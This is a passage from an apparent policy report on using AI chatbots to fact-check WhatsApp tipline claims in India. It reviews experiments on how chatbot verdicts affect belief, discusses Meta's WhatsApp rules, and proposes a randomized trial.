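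Specialised software does better on real photographs with false captions. A detector called Sniffer checks whether a picture fits its caption, then searches the web for its original context. On a standard test collection, it recognised 86.9% of the false pairings and 91.8% of the true ones. If a tipline received 1,000 captioned photographs, 200 of them with false captions, Sniffer would catch 174 of the false ones at those rates. It would also flag 66 of the 800 correctly captioned photographs, so more than a quarter of its warnings would be wrong. Sniffer is therefore useful for deciding which photographs a human should look at first, but too unreliable to send verdicts directly to users.

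### What chatbot verdicts do to beliefs

The first large experiment on this question, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), had discouraging results. The 2,159 American participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some saw no fact-checks, some saw human ones, and others saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5 or could choose to see them. Half of the participants reported whether they believed each headline, and the other half reported whether they would share it.

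ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. It called four true headlines false and gave no clear verdict on the other 13. Human fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false by 18 percentage points. Showing everyone ChatGPT's verdicts reduced that ability by 4.5 points, a change that could be due to chance. The harm was clearer when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong or unclear. Belief in true headlines that it had called false fell by about 13 points, and belief in false headlines on which it gave no clear verdict rose by about 9.

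Chatbots have improved greatly since then. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Chatbots* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reported two experiments with 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each with a GPT-5.1 chatbot that searched the web, and rated it again. One chatbot was set up to lean left and another to lean right. Participants used both in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

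The chatbots correctly labelled 80–91% of true headlines and 85–91% of false ones. People trusted a headline more when the chatbot called it true and less when it called it false, even when the chatbot was wrong.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, experiment 1 | Change in trust, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | Correct | −0.78 | −0.85 |
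| False | Wrong | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline therefore lowered trust in it as much as a correct verdict raised it. On these figures, a chatbot that was right about only half of true headlines would leave trust in them roughly unchanged. Accuracy probably explains most of the difference from the 2023 study, since ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed only 15% of true headlines.

The chatbot's political slant made little difference. It mattered only for true headlines that were far from a participant's own politics. These gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed politically distant. This is encouraging for India, where party loyalty is one of the main reasons to doubt that fact-checks work, though the experiments tested only American politics.

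The experiments probably overstate how well the chatbots work, for two reasons. No group rated the headlines twice without talking to a chatbot, so some of the change may reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted. The chatbots also had instructions to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and the false headlines came from sites of that kind. In effect, the chatbots were often restating human fact-checks, which would not exist for a new rumour.

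A chatbot might also join a group conversation. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) tested a bot that sent personalised replies to members of an online network. In networks with the bot, members' beliefs moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points, compared with 0.10 in networks without it. These members had agreed to join a study, whereas relatives in a family group might be less patient with a machine that corrects them.

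### Whether people learn to judge for themselves

Talking to a chatbot seems to help people judge the claim under discussion but not later ones. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people in the United States and Britain for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four pairs of headlines and images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

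Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points while people had the chatbot. Accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. Rani and colleagues suggest that participants came to depend on the chatbot.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. Nobody did the same tasks without a chatbot, so the decline could also have come from boredom or harder items. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. The study also lost more than a third of the 105 people it recruited. It does give good reason to doubt that these conversations taught people much.

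*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that tested corrections of real photographs with false captions on about 2,200 people, roughly 890 of them in India. A comparison group saw no correction, a second group saw links to sources, and a third read a written explanation. The fourth talked to a chatbot that followed Sniffer's checking steps, asking about the picture, the caption and the source before giving its verdict.

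Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was better at telling true claims from false by 0.097 standard deviations, which puts its average member ahead of about 54% of the comparison group. The links and the written explanation produced no detectable gain. But all three corrections reduced people's stated willingness to share false claims by 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations. A tipline that aims to slow forwarding may do as well with a simple link as with a chatbot.

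A week later, none of the gains in judgement remained. Across the three countries, the chatbot group's judgement had declined slightly relative to the comparison group's, though the difference could be due to chance. In India the decline was large, at 0.38 standard deviations, but only when measured from the last false item each person saw in the first session. That starting point is unreliable because each Indian participant judged only two or three items in that session. It is safer to conclude that one conversation had no lasting benefit than that it made people worse. The lessons in Bihar, which did have lasting effects, were much longer and made students practise checking claims themselves.

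### What WhatsApp allows

WhatsApp users in India have one general chatbot inside the app, Meta AI, which is run by WhatsApp's owner. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?*, no other chatbot is available through the app's AI button and search bar. Suzgun and colleagues did not include Meta AI among the six chatbots they tested, so the Hindi scores they report do not show how accurate it is.

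Rival assistants used to be available as WhatsApp contacts. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban them from the WhatsApp Business Platform, which organisations use to connect their own software to the app. ChatGPT left WhatsApp in mid-January 2026, and 50 million users lost access, according to *The Fight for the AI Layer* (Law, 2026). Meta argued that the platform was not designed for general-purpose assistants and that people could reach them elsewhere.

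Competition authorities objected. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rivals while the Commission investigates (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). But Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated in October, allows outside assistants only where the law requires it. It lists markets in Europe, plus Brazil and Türkiye, but not India, so an Indian user who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT has to copy the message into another app.

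The ban is less likely to apply to fact-checkers' bots. It covers services whose main product is an AI assistant, but organisations may still use AI as a supporting feature, as the law firm TLT explains in *AI chatbots and competition law*. A tipline that uses AI to match messages to its own fact-checks should be allowed. A bot that judges any claim a user sends is harder to classify, and Meta would be the first to decide whether to allow it.

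Since 1 October 2026 Meta has charged tiplines, like every other organisation on the platform, for each reply to a user. Organisations can send ordinary replies only within 24 hours of a user's message. New fact-checks usually take longer, so they would have to go out as template messages, which Meta approves in advance. The 24-hour limit therefore favours AI chatbots, which can answer instantly, over careful human fact-checking.

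Using Meta AI for fact-checks would trade independence for reach. It needs no phone number or subscription, so it can reach people who have never heard of a tipline. But relying on it would give one foreign company control of the app, the chatbot and the rules for competing fact-checkers. He and colleagues note that xAI configured Grok to be "not woke", which shows how easily an owner can shape a chatbot's politics.

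### A trial on a working tipline

The main argument for chatbots is speed. Many tipline users ask about a new claim within hours, long before a human could publish a verdict. A chatbot that answered in seconds, in the user's language, could reach people while they are still deciding whether to forward a message. If it were right nine times in ten, it would correct far more false beliefs than it created.

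A chatbot's mistakes could spread as fast as its correct answers. He and colleagues found that their chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts on the same headline, so a wrong answer would reach nearly everyone who asked about it. A human fact-checker's mistake also misleads many people, but an editor usually reads the draft first. Chatbots also seem most likely to be wrong in the first hours of a riot or a war, when the stakes are highest and there is little information for them to find.

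Indian fact-checkers could test which of these matters more by randomly assigning tipline users to three versions of the service. All three would send an existing fact-check if there was one. Otherwise, the first group would wait for a human verdict, as people do now. The second would immediately get a chatbot's answer with its sources and a stated confidence level. The third would get the chatbot's draft after an editor had approved it, ideally within a few hours.

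Checkers would then investigate a random sample of claims from each group without seeing the chatbot's answers. The sample should include true claims, voice notes and miscaptioned pictures, in Hindi and at least one other Indian language. The researchers would report errors separately for breaking news and for claims that accuse a named person or a religious group. They would have to correct any wrong answer they found, and stop sending unapproved answers about accusations if those errors became common.

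Three days after each request, the tipline would ask the user how accurate the claim was, whether they had forwarded it, and whether they had posted the answer in the chat where they first saw it. A month later it would ask them to judge new claims without help, to test for the dependence that Rani and colleagues suspect. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 respondents in each group, or 4,800 in all. The main obstacle is low response rates, since only 1–2% of subscribers answered the survey in Zimbabwe. People who had asked a question themselves might be more willing to respond, but the trial would probably need several tiplines and an election season to reach that number.
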